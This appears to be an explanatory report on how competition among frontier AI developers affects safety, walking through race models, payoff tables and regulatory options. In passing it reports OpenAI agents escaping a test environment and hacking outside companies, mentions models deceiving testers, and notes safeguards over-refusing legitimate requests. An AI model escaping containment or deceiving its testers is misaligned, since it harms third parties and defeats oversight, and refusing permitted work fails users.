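# Competition, regulation and the safety of frontier AI development

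## What competitive pressure and regulation mean in AI development

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies do most of this work, and they compete for customers, investors, researchers and computer chips. Their models can write software and help with scientific research, but they can also help an attacker break into a computer network, and some researchers fear that later models will escape human control. Preventing such harm takes time and money. Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals do not.

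Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued early on in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this competitive pressure can leave everyone worse off, including the developers. They described safety as a collective-action problem, a situation in which every member of a group would gain if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. They wrote three years before ChatGPT, when the industry had few products to sell, and said they were analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

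### The developers and the value of being first

Three American companies lead at the end of 2026: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). They are close together. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models shared first place on the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google just behind. All three companies then released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported a mid-November ranking by users' votes in which Meta came third and the best Chinese model twentieth.

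A developer with a small lead over its competitors can lose it through a short delay. An extra month of testing, for example, would erase a two-week lead but only slightly reduce a two-year one.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several sources of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from reaching a capability or a market before rivals. One is user data. People's prompts and corrections show a developer where its model fails, especially on rare requests it could not have foreseen. The developer trains on them, and the improved model draws more users. AI also speeds up AI research. A company with the best internal model can use it to write code for the next one, and so pull further ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document for Anthropic's public share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as claiming that it will lose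 to its rivals if it does not get this loop working.

Established customers are slow to change AI suppliers because they would have to redo work. An AI agent has to learn its user's habits again, and a business has to rebuild software it designed around a particular model. PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, has a half-life of six to twelve months, and that switching costs last longer.

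Developers also compete for revenue, which pays for the next model. By 2023 the computation behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold a year for a decade, and Choi and colleagues infer that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion. Anthropic also raised $107 billion from public investors and a private placement, and Pejic, an investor, thinks its access to public investors will push OpenAI out of the leading group. That has not happened so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic together top Epoch's index.

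Being first may be worth less than the developers seem to believe. OpenAI opened the market with ChatGPT and in 2025 earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic. But forecasts for 2026 from *The Economist*, relayed by Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, put Anthropic at $53 billion and OpenAI at $35 billion (the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which favours Anthropic in the comparison). Programming tools had overtaken chatbots as the main source of income, and Anthropic was ahead in those. Askell and colleagues point out that followers in general can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers want and what regulators will allow. A lead that is easy to lose affects safety in two ways. It makes any one victory less valuable, but it also means that a company can lose first place through a two-month delay, so the incentive to hurry persists if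 the competition has no end point.

### Safety effort and its price

Safety effort is the computing power, staff and testing time that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models, along with its willingness to accept delays for that purpose. In practice, a team tries to make a newly trained model misbehave, for example by writing working attack software, helping with a biological weapon or deceiving its testers. The team then builds safeguards, tests again, and decides who may use the model and for what. For Askell and colleagues, responsible development also includes being prepared to abandon a project that does not meet the standard.

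Each of these steps can slow a company down or reduce its sales. Chips running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time. Safeguards also turn away customers with legitimate requests. TecAdmin repeats a claim from Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version, which implies that such blocks are common enough to be worth reducing. Restricting access gives up revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Companies may also lack time for these steps. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93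 pages of risks*.

The trade-off is only partial, however, because some safety work also improves the product. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted, and he found most users' reactions negative. Training a model to follow its user's intentions is safety work that customers will pay for. Early testing can also save money. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to an Anthropic filing quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Safety and speed conflict most over work whose benefit buyers cannot see, or which protects people who are not customers.

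### A two-developer example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models into a market worth 10 (in billions of dollars, say). Each can test its model fully or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they share the market equally and get 5 each. If only one rushes, it takes 8 and leaves 2 for the other. Every rushed release carries a risk of an accident, and the expected cost of that accident is 2 to each developer, because the public would lose trust in both, and 6 to everyone else. The numbers are invented. Subtracting the accident costs from the market shares gives these payoffs, A's first:

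| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A rushes | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be cautious, A gets 6 by rushing and 5 by being cautious. If A expects B to rush, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. Rushing is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although both prefer the outcome in which each gets 5. Mutual rushing is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual caution is not an equilibrium, because either developer could gain by rushing instead. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

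The table omits the expected cost of 6 that each rushed release imposes on everyone else. This cost is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. When both developers rush, the public bears an expected cost of 12, but this doesn't change either developer's calculation. Each rushed release also imposes a smaller externality on the other developer, a cost of 2 from lost trust.

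Developers choose how long to test their systems, and they watch each other. Suppose developers A and B each plan twelve weeks of testing. A cuts its testing to ten weeks to release first, B responds by cutting to eight, and A then cuts to six. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety in response to one another until all are less safe than each would prefer. Askell and colleagues took the idea from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and others, and added that the cutting could go on until even the winner gains little. They argued that drug companies, which also have strong reasons to reach the market early, do not behave like this because regulation, liability and customers have raised that industry's minimum safety standard to a level most people accept.

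Changing one payoff is enough to make mutual caution stable. Suppose courts would treat B's longer tests as proof that A could have taken more care, so a developer that rushes alone expects to pay damages of 2. The lone rusher's payoff then falls from 6 to 4. A developer that expects its rival to be cautious now gets 5 by being cautious and 4 by rushing, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual caution. Mutual rushing is still an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to rush gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. Which equilibrium comes about depends on how much the developers trust each other to be cautious. If A assigns probability *p* to B's being cautious, caution is worth 5*p* to A and rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so A is cautious only if *p* is above one half.

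Askell and colleagues set out the general form of this comparison and drew five factors from it. One is trust, the *p* of the example, and the others are the four payoffs. Cooperation becomes more likely when developers gain more from mutual caution, lose less from being the only cautious one, gain less from rushing alone, and lose more from mutual rushing. Only the 5 and the 6 in the table determine whether mutual caution is stable, because a developer compares those two payoffs when it expects its rival to be careful. The other two matter when it expects its rival to rush.

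The example leaves out the fact that developers compete again with every new model. This repetition makes cooperation easier, since a company that rushes one release can expect its rival to retaliate on the next. The example also leaves out obstacles to cooperation. A developer often cannot tell how carefully its rival has tested, and may cut its own safety effort without noticing.

Even so, people in the industry describe their position in these terms. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote that no developer could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

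### Degrees of regulatory control

The lightest policy is laissez-faire, which imposes no AI-specific obligations and leaves safety to markets, reputation and general law. Companies still have reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous and people who are harmed can sue. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and even its maker cannot do so very well. Much of the harm would fall on third parties. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its owners have no more incentive to avoid a catastrophe far beyond its means than one that would only bankrupt it.

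A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no authority can enforce, such as a promise to test for certain dangers or to hold back a model that fails. Apart from the embarrassment of breaking it, the promise leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged, so it works mainly by raising trust. Trust doesn't help in the original example, because rushing has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to be careful. If the lone rusher's payoff is 4, a believable promise could determine whether the developers rush.

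Disclosure duties are the first step with legal force. A law may require developers to publish their safety plans and test results or to report accidents, without setting a required level of safety for their models. Customers, investors and rivals can then use these reports to judge developers, provided the reports are true. Audits bring in outsiders to check them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed independent monitors inside the laboratories and emergency shutdown powers.

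Under an approval rule, a developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees. The rule can apply before release or before training. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes the White House's August 2026 plan to vet the most advanced models before release. Approval before training matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. An approval rule prevents developers from rushing, but only if the authority can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. An authority that cannot will be too strict or too lax, and Askell and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet measure the risks well.

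The heaviest control is a shared limit on how fast developers may advance AI, such as a cap on the computing power any developer may use for training. Its purpose is pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible so that safety work can catch up. Lighter controls can also slow a developer down, but only as a side effect.

The number of developers a rule binds can matter as much as its strictness. When a rule binds all competitors, none of them falls behind the others by obeying it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, cites European limits on lead in electronics. Every manufacturer that wanted to sell in Europe had to change its solder, so none had to compete there with a rival that still used lead. In the two-developer example, if every rushed release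 carries a penalty of 2, a developer that rushes alone gets 4 and developers that both rush get −1 each. Caution is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other. A penalty on A alone would make A cautious, but B would take most of the market. National AI laws risk the same result if developers can move abroad or if the laws do not cover foreign rivals.

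### Three separate claims

People who argue about AI races often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that competition lowers safety, that regulation raises it, and that reducing competition does more good than harm.

Competition lowers safety in the example. A single developer with the whole market would test, because it would get 10 by testing and 8 by rushing. The result depends on the payoffs. If customers could see which model was safer and paid for that safety, competition would raise it. Choi and colleagues also find conditions in which competing firms release too late because each hopes to learn from the other's experience.

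Regulation could be worth having even if competition did no harm. Suppose releasing early brought the single developer an extra 3 in sales. It would then get 11 by rushing and 10 by testing, so it would rush even without a rival, because the public would still bear the cost of 6. Whether an actual law would correct this depends on what regulators know and can enforce. Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can hold back innovation and even increase the danger.

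The claim about reducing competition needs the most support, since rivalry has benefits as well as risks. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth in November, the same month that Google and OpenAI were releasing new models. Slower development would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and having fewer developers would give those that remained more power. Someone can therefore accept that competition lowers safety and that regulation raises it, and still want competition to continue. Askell and colleagues explicitly said that developers can cooperate on safety without ceasing to compete. In the example with a penalty on every rushed release, A and B still compete for a market worth 10, using tested models.

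## Formal models of how rivalry lowers safety

The two-developer example assumed payoffs that made rushing attractive. Formal models start instead with a description of the race, including who gets the prize, what a developer loses by taking precautions, and what each developer knows about its rivals. The models then derive how much safety the developers would give up. They can show which features of a race lead developers to cut safety, including some that are not obvious, but they can't show how unsafe actual AI development is because their inputs are mostly invented.

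### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Askell and colleagues used the 2016 version of this model.

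Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while two teams' capabilities typically differ by about three. If *µ* is 0.1, the teams are almost equally capable, so the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes fewer precautions.

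A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity need not mean hostility. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may bring little advantage, or because the disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firm cares about.

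Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εes*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

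*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is below *en*. If *µ* is equal to *en* or higher, cutting never pays and every team chooses *s* = 1.

When *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, so the disaster risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but with five teams it is still 60%. The number of rivals matters because cutting safety by *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ* however many teams are racing, but the team suffers from its own cut only if it wins. In a race of five, its chance of winning is one in five.

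### What rivals know about each other

In this model, the race is more dangerous on average when teams know their relative positions, even though a team that knows it has a big lead can take precautions without falling behind.

Suppose two teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level more than Δ lower, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower gives up when (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps at *µ* = 1,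 the risk is about 42%, compared with zero when the teams know neither capability.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the danger comes from weak teams, which can win only by taking risks. A small cut lets a team overtake rivals slightly better than itself. The gain from this equals the loss when

*es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′),

where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so stronger teams are safer. The disaster risk is then 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), provided *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 this comes to 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or about 56%.

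The formulas give these disaster risks at *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance lowers the risk because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. In a close race between informed teams, a small cut in safety decides the winner. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the model's inputs. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

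The comparison between public and private knowledge also rests on the extreme assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* instead treats the result as partly luck, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival can then reveal a wide gap, after which both compete less, or a narrow one, after which both cut safety. An earlier draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. In the simulation plotted there, this happens once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge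 is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance remains at least as safe as either.

Frontier developers today know a good deal about one another's released models, because independent organisations rank them, and the leaders are close together. That combination is dangerous in the formal model of Armstrong and colleagues. The result is not an argument against publishing safety tests, because the teams in these formal models learn how capable their rivals are. A developer that learns how carefully its rival has tested may gain a reason to trust it, and in the two-developer example that trust could be enough to keep both cautious.

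### The number of rivals

At either level of enmity, five teams were more dangerous than two in every column of the table. Two teams can be more dangerous than five when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters much more than corner-cutting. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, the disaster risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. All teams with a capability below 3 cut some safety in the race of five, while only those below 1.5 do in the race of two. But the winner is the best of the five, so it is usually near the top of the range and cuts little. At *µ* = 8 the difference is larger, with a risk of 1.2% for two teams and 0.1% for five. Armstrong and colleagues didn't think this justified splitting teams up except in very specific situations, and they recommended encouraging groups to merge.

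In the previous model, a team has a fixed capability, and safety subtracts from its score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first but has less left for safety, which raises the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

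Suppose an industry has a fixed pool of resources. Dividing it among more firms leads them to spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. With enough firms, the danger becomes so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race.

A firm can have good reason to build AGI even if it expects to lose by doing so. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI brings a catastrophe with probability 0.4 whoever builds it, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stands aside while a rival builds AGI can expect −8, because the catastrophe would still hit it. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each prefers building it to watching a rival do so. Dziuda, in an interview with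 her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), said that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The school's account uses this to explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. Bueno de Mesquita added that such companies may want common rules out of self-interest, since these would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

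Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than this, because developers can spend on safety as well as speed, but they increase the risk when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore lower the risk in an industry with many firms and raise it in one with few.

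Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limits on resources, binding commitments, mergers and a cautious public AGI project can each improve welfare in some circumstances. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

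These conclusions are hard to apply because nobody knows what the critical number is for the AI industry, or whether the industry is already above it. The result about dividing a fixed pool also doesn't cover the usual case, in which a new competitor adds to total resources by bringing its own investors and chips. To illustrate how large the effect of racing might be, Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that three competing developers would get through a critical period of AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, though the inputs are largely assumptions.

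### Releasing too early and releasing too late

Rivalry can also lead developers to release a finished model earlier or later. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a developer can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The product is unsafe with probability *λ*. A firm without competitors earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product does damage as soon as it is released and costs the firm *L* in liability.

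Early release reveals for certain whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it after the first period, which prevents further harm. Private testing ("beta testing" in the paper) detects an unsafe product only with probability *β*, but it never flags a safe one as unsafe.

With two firms, each gains a third source of information by watching what happens to the other's product. AI developers use similar methods, so their products may share faults, in which case one firm's accident is a warning to its rival. A firm that waits for this information loses market share if its rival releases a safe product first, because the rival then keeps a share *k*, which is more than half.

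The model's formulas give the payoffs below for two sets of inputs. In both, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the liability *L* is 1, and profits in the second period count as much as profits in the first. In the left-hand column, the products have a 55% chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. In the right-hand column, the products have a 60% chance of being unsafe, testing detects 75% of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market.

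| What the two firms do | Payoff with perfect tests, *k* = 80% | Payoff with weaker tests, *k* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.175 each | 0.100 each |
| Both test first | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |
| One releases early, the other tests | 0.260 for the early firm, 0.090 for the other | 0.040 for the early firm, 0.160 for the other |

With perfect tests, both firms would be better off if both waited than if both released early. But each firm gains by releasing early whatever its rival does. It gets 0.26 instead of 0.225 if the rival waits, and 0.175 instead of 0.09 if the rival releases early. Both therefore release untested products. The payoffs are ranked as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but here the ranking follows from the firms' probabilities and market shares.

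With weaker tests and a smaller reward for being first, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Each hopes that the other will release its product and find out whether it is safe. Neither releases, and each earns 0.069 instead of the 0.1 it could have earned. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It can happen even if the products have unrelated faults, because a firm that waits may get the whole market if its rival's product fails.

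Waiting "too long" here means longer than would maximise the firms' combined profit, which is not necessarily too long for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product would do very great harm to society and the two periods count about equally, society is best off if neither firm releases early. Free-riding on a rival's experiment may then protect the public. The race to release early has no such benefit, since both the firms and the public would prefer the firms to wait.

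The probability that a product is unsafe affects whether firms race or wait too long. Suppose *L* is 1, the periods count equally and early release would be unprofitable for a firm that had only one period to sell in. As the probability rises, the conditions can first produce a race, then too much waiting, until neither firm would release early in any case. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. Shared faults do too, although they also let a firm learn from its rival. If a firm's own product turns out to be safe, its rival's is then probably safe too, so the firm will have to share the market and a head start is worth more.

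In some cases each firm's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If the products in the perfect-test example had unrelated faults, a firm that expected its rival to wait would get 0.349 by waiting and 0.310 by releasing early. If it expected its rival to release early, it would get 0.288 by waiting and 0.299 by releasing early too. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to wait, and also for both to release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases to fear of missing out, and a believable promise to wait could prevent them. In the original perfect-test example, such a promise would fail because each firm gains by releasing early even if it is sure its rival will wait.

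Liability changes these decisions. For a firm without competitors, Choi and colleagues calculate that private and public interests coincide when

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *D* is the total harm to society from an unsafe product and *C* is the benefit to consumers from a safe one for every 1 of profit. If *D* is 100 and *C* is 3, the right liability is 25. Making the firm pay the full 100 would make it too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit of a safe product and would pay for all the harm of an unsafe one.

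With two firms, this formula aligns their combined interest with society's, but each can still gain at the other's expense by releasing first. In the perfect-test example, raising *L* from 1 to just over 1.31 would stop the race by making waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. But a liability that high might be too high for a firm without rivals. Choi and colleagues prefer to reduce the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want to encourage more varied approaches to AI so that fewer products share the same faults. They think rules based on risk assessments, as in the European Union's AI Act, may be justified where such measures are too weak.

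### How much depends on the assumptions

The results of all these models depend heavily on the size of the prize for winning. In the perfect-test example, reducing the early firm's share from 80% to 60% would end the race without any change in the law. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing would be the best choice for each side under the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, but argues that these advocates may overestimate the gain from winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. OpenAI's loss of its early commercial lead also suggests that the gain from winning may be smaller than they assume.

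A competitor that has fallen behind doesn't always take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that lags its rival won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, if its capability is limited or it is only moderately hostile to the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, falling behind is more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team must then cut safety to have any chance of winning.

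Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But frontier developers sell and test their models at the same time, so a company in third place can cause an accident too. In their draft, Emery and colleagues let overall safety depend on both the winner's and the loser's precautions, and found that the risk rises with the weight given to the loser's. This is because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and because each team relies partly on the other for safety. In the race between two ignorant teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the disaster risk was 50%. Their formula raises it to 75% if both teams' precautions count equally. Assuming that only the winner is dangerous therefore makes the race look safer than it is, although assuming a single prize exaggerates the incentive to race.

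The models also assume that safety work only slows development, or leave safety spending out, as Choi and colleagues do. But some safety work also makes an AI model easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should prevent many kinds of accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats safety as an ordinary investment, with an AI provider and the firms that use its model each choosing how much to invest to maximise profit.

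The race model can include precautions that don't slow a team down. Suppose this is true of the first 0.3 of safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, five ignorant teams would then choose a safety of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the disaster risk would fall from 80% to 70%. Two teams would stay at 0.5, because they were already taking all the free precautions and any further ones would slow them down as before. Free safety thus sets a minimum, which depends on the type of danger, but teams can still gain speed by giving up safety above it. Customers can't tell when a company skips a safety test, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

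A firm that thinks its rival will build AGI anyway, and just as dangerously, ignores the loss from a shared catastrophe because it can't avoid that loss by standing aside. In the earlier AGI calculation, the winner expected −2 and a firm that stood aside expected −8, a difference of 6. If each firm lost 200 in the catastrophe instead of 20, they would expect −74 and −80, and the difference would still be 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result in a model of two identical firms that choose when to invest and deploy. Under some conditions, both deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose by it, even if the shared catastrophe is made larger.

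The result weakens if a firm can make AGI safer by building it carefully, or can persuade its rival to wait. It also changes if the firm that causes the harm loses more than the others. In the calculation, making whoever causes the catastrophe pay more than 15 would cancel the advantage of 6, since the firm expects to pay with probability 0.4. No court could collect that payment after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the legal system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability would still deter, because a firm deciding whether to deploy can't know whether a failure would be total or survivable. Both kinds of failure come from the same fault, so a firm that holds back an uncertified system for fear of being sued over a smaller accident also reduces the chance of the worst one.

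## Formal models of self-restraint, safety rules and speed limits

In most of the race models described so far, each developer decides once how careful to be. Real developers watch each other for years and can change speed in response, so they may be able to restrain one another without a regulator. Other models add an outside rule, such as a minimum safety effort, a higher price for computing power, a penalty for skipping precautions or a limit on speed.

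### Restraint without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. Each firm can advance its capability at any speed up to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate (the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) is positive. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrink at the lower rate *β* when its rival does.

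To illustrate with invented numbers, let *α* be 40% a year, *β* 20% a year and *g* one half. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 10% a year. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points but avoids the hazard. When the hazard is below 10% a year, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and they do not pace forever in any equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study.

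Now suppose a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever it does. Slowing to the safe speed costs the leader half of its own 40% growth, or 20 points, because the rival keeps taking profits from it at the same rate as before. The slowdown does stop the danger for a while, since the leader determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. It is worth 20 points of growth only if the hazard is above 20% a year. The two cutoffs are

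(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*,

which are 10% and 20% here. Between them, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Above 20%, racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing still is.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as it did in the two-developer example once a developer that rushed alone had to pay damages. A firm that wrongly trusts its rival can lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a leader that slows down for a rival that never reciprocates earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The firms can also support pacing with the threat that if either one stops pacing, both will race forever.

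In the low range, by contrast, trust would not help, because the firms count only their own profits and agree that racing is better. A hazard of 8% a year adds up to a 55% chance of disaster over ten years, yet in the example it is too low for the firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about losses to society would slow down more readily. If firms ignore those losses, harm to outsiders is still a reason to regulate.

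Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it reduces the growth firms give up. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5% and 10%.

Pacing can fail if the frontier is already far beyond the threshold, because the firms would have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, without growth and still exposed to the danger. The further behind safety is, the longer the wait and the less likely the firms are to restrain themselves. With a hazard of 15% a year and a discount rate of 25%, the model's formulas imply that two level firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 15 months, and would otherwise keep racing.

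Firms can also sustain unsafe arrangements. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than they would by pacing.

### Hidden capabilities

Retaliation works only if firms can see each other's progress. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys the system. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can then race unobserved for the whole lag. Once its rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't catch up, because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

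In the example, with a hazard of 11% a year and the same discount rate, the formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months. If systems stay hidden for longer than that, cheating is the better choice and pacing collapses. With a hazard of 15%, the maximum is about four years, because the cheat has more to lose from the race it starts. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

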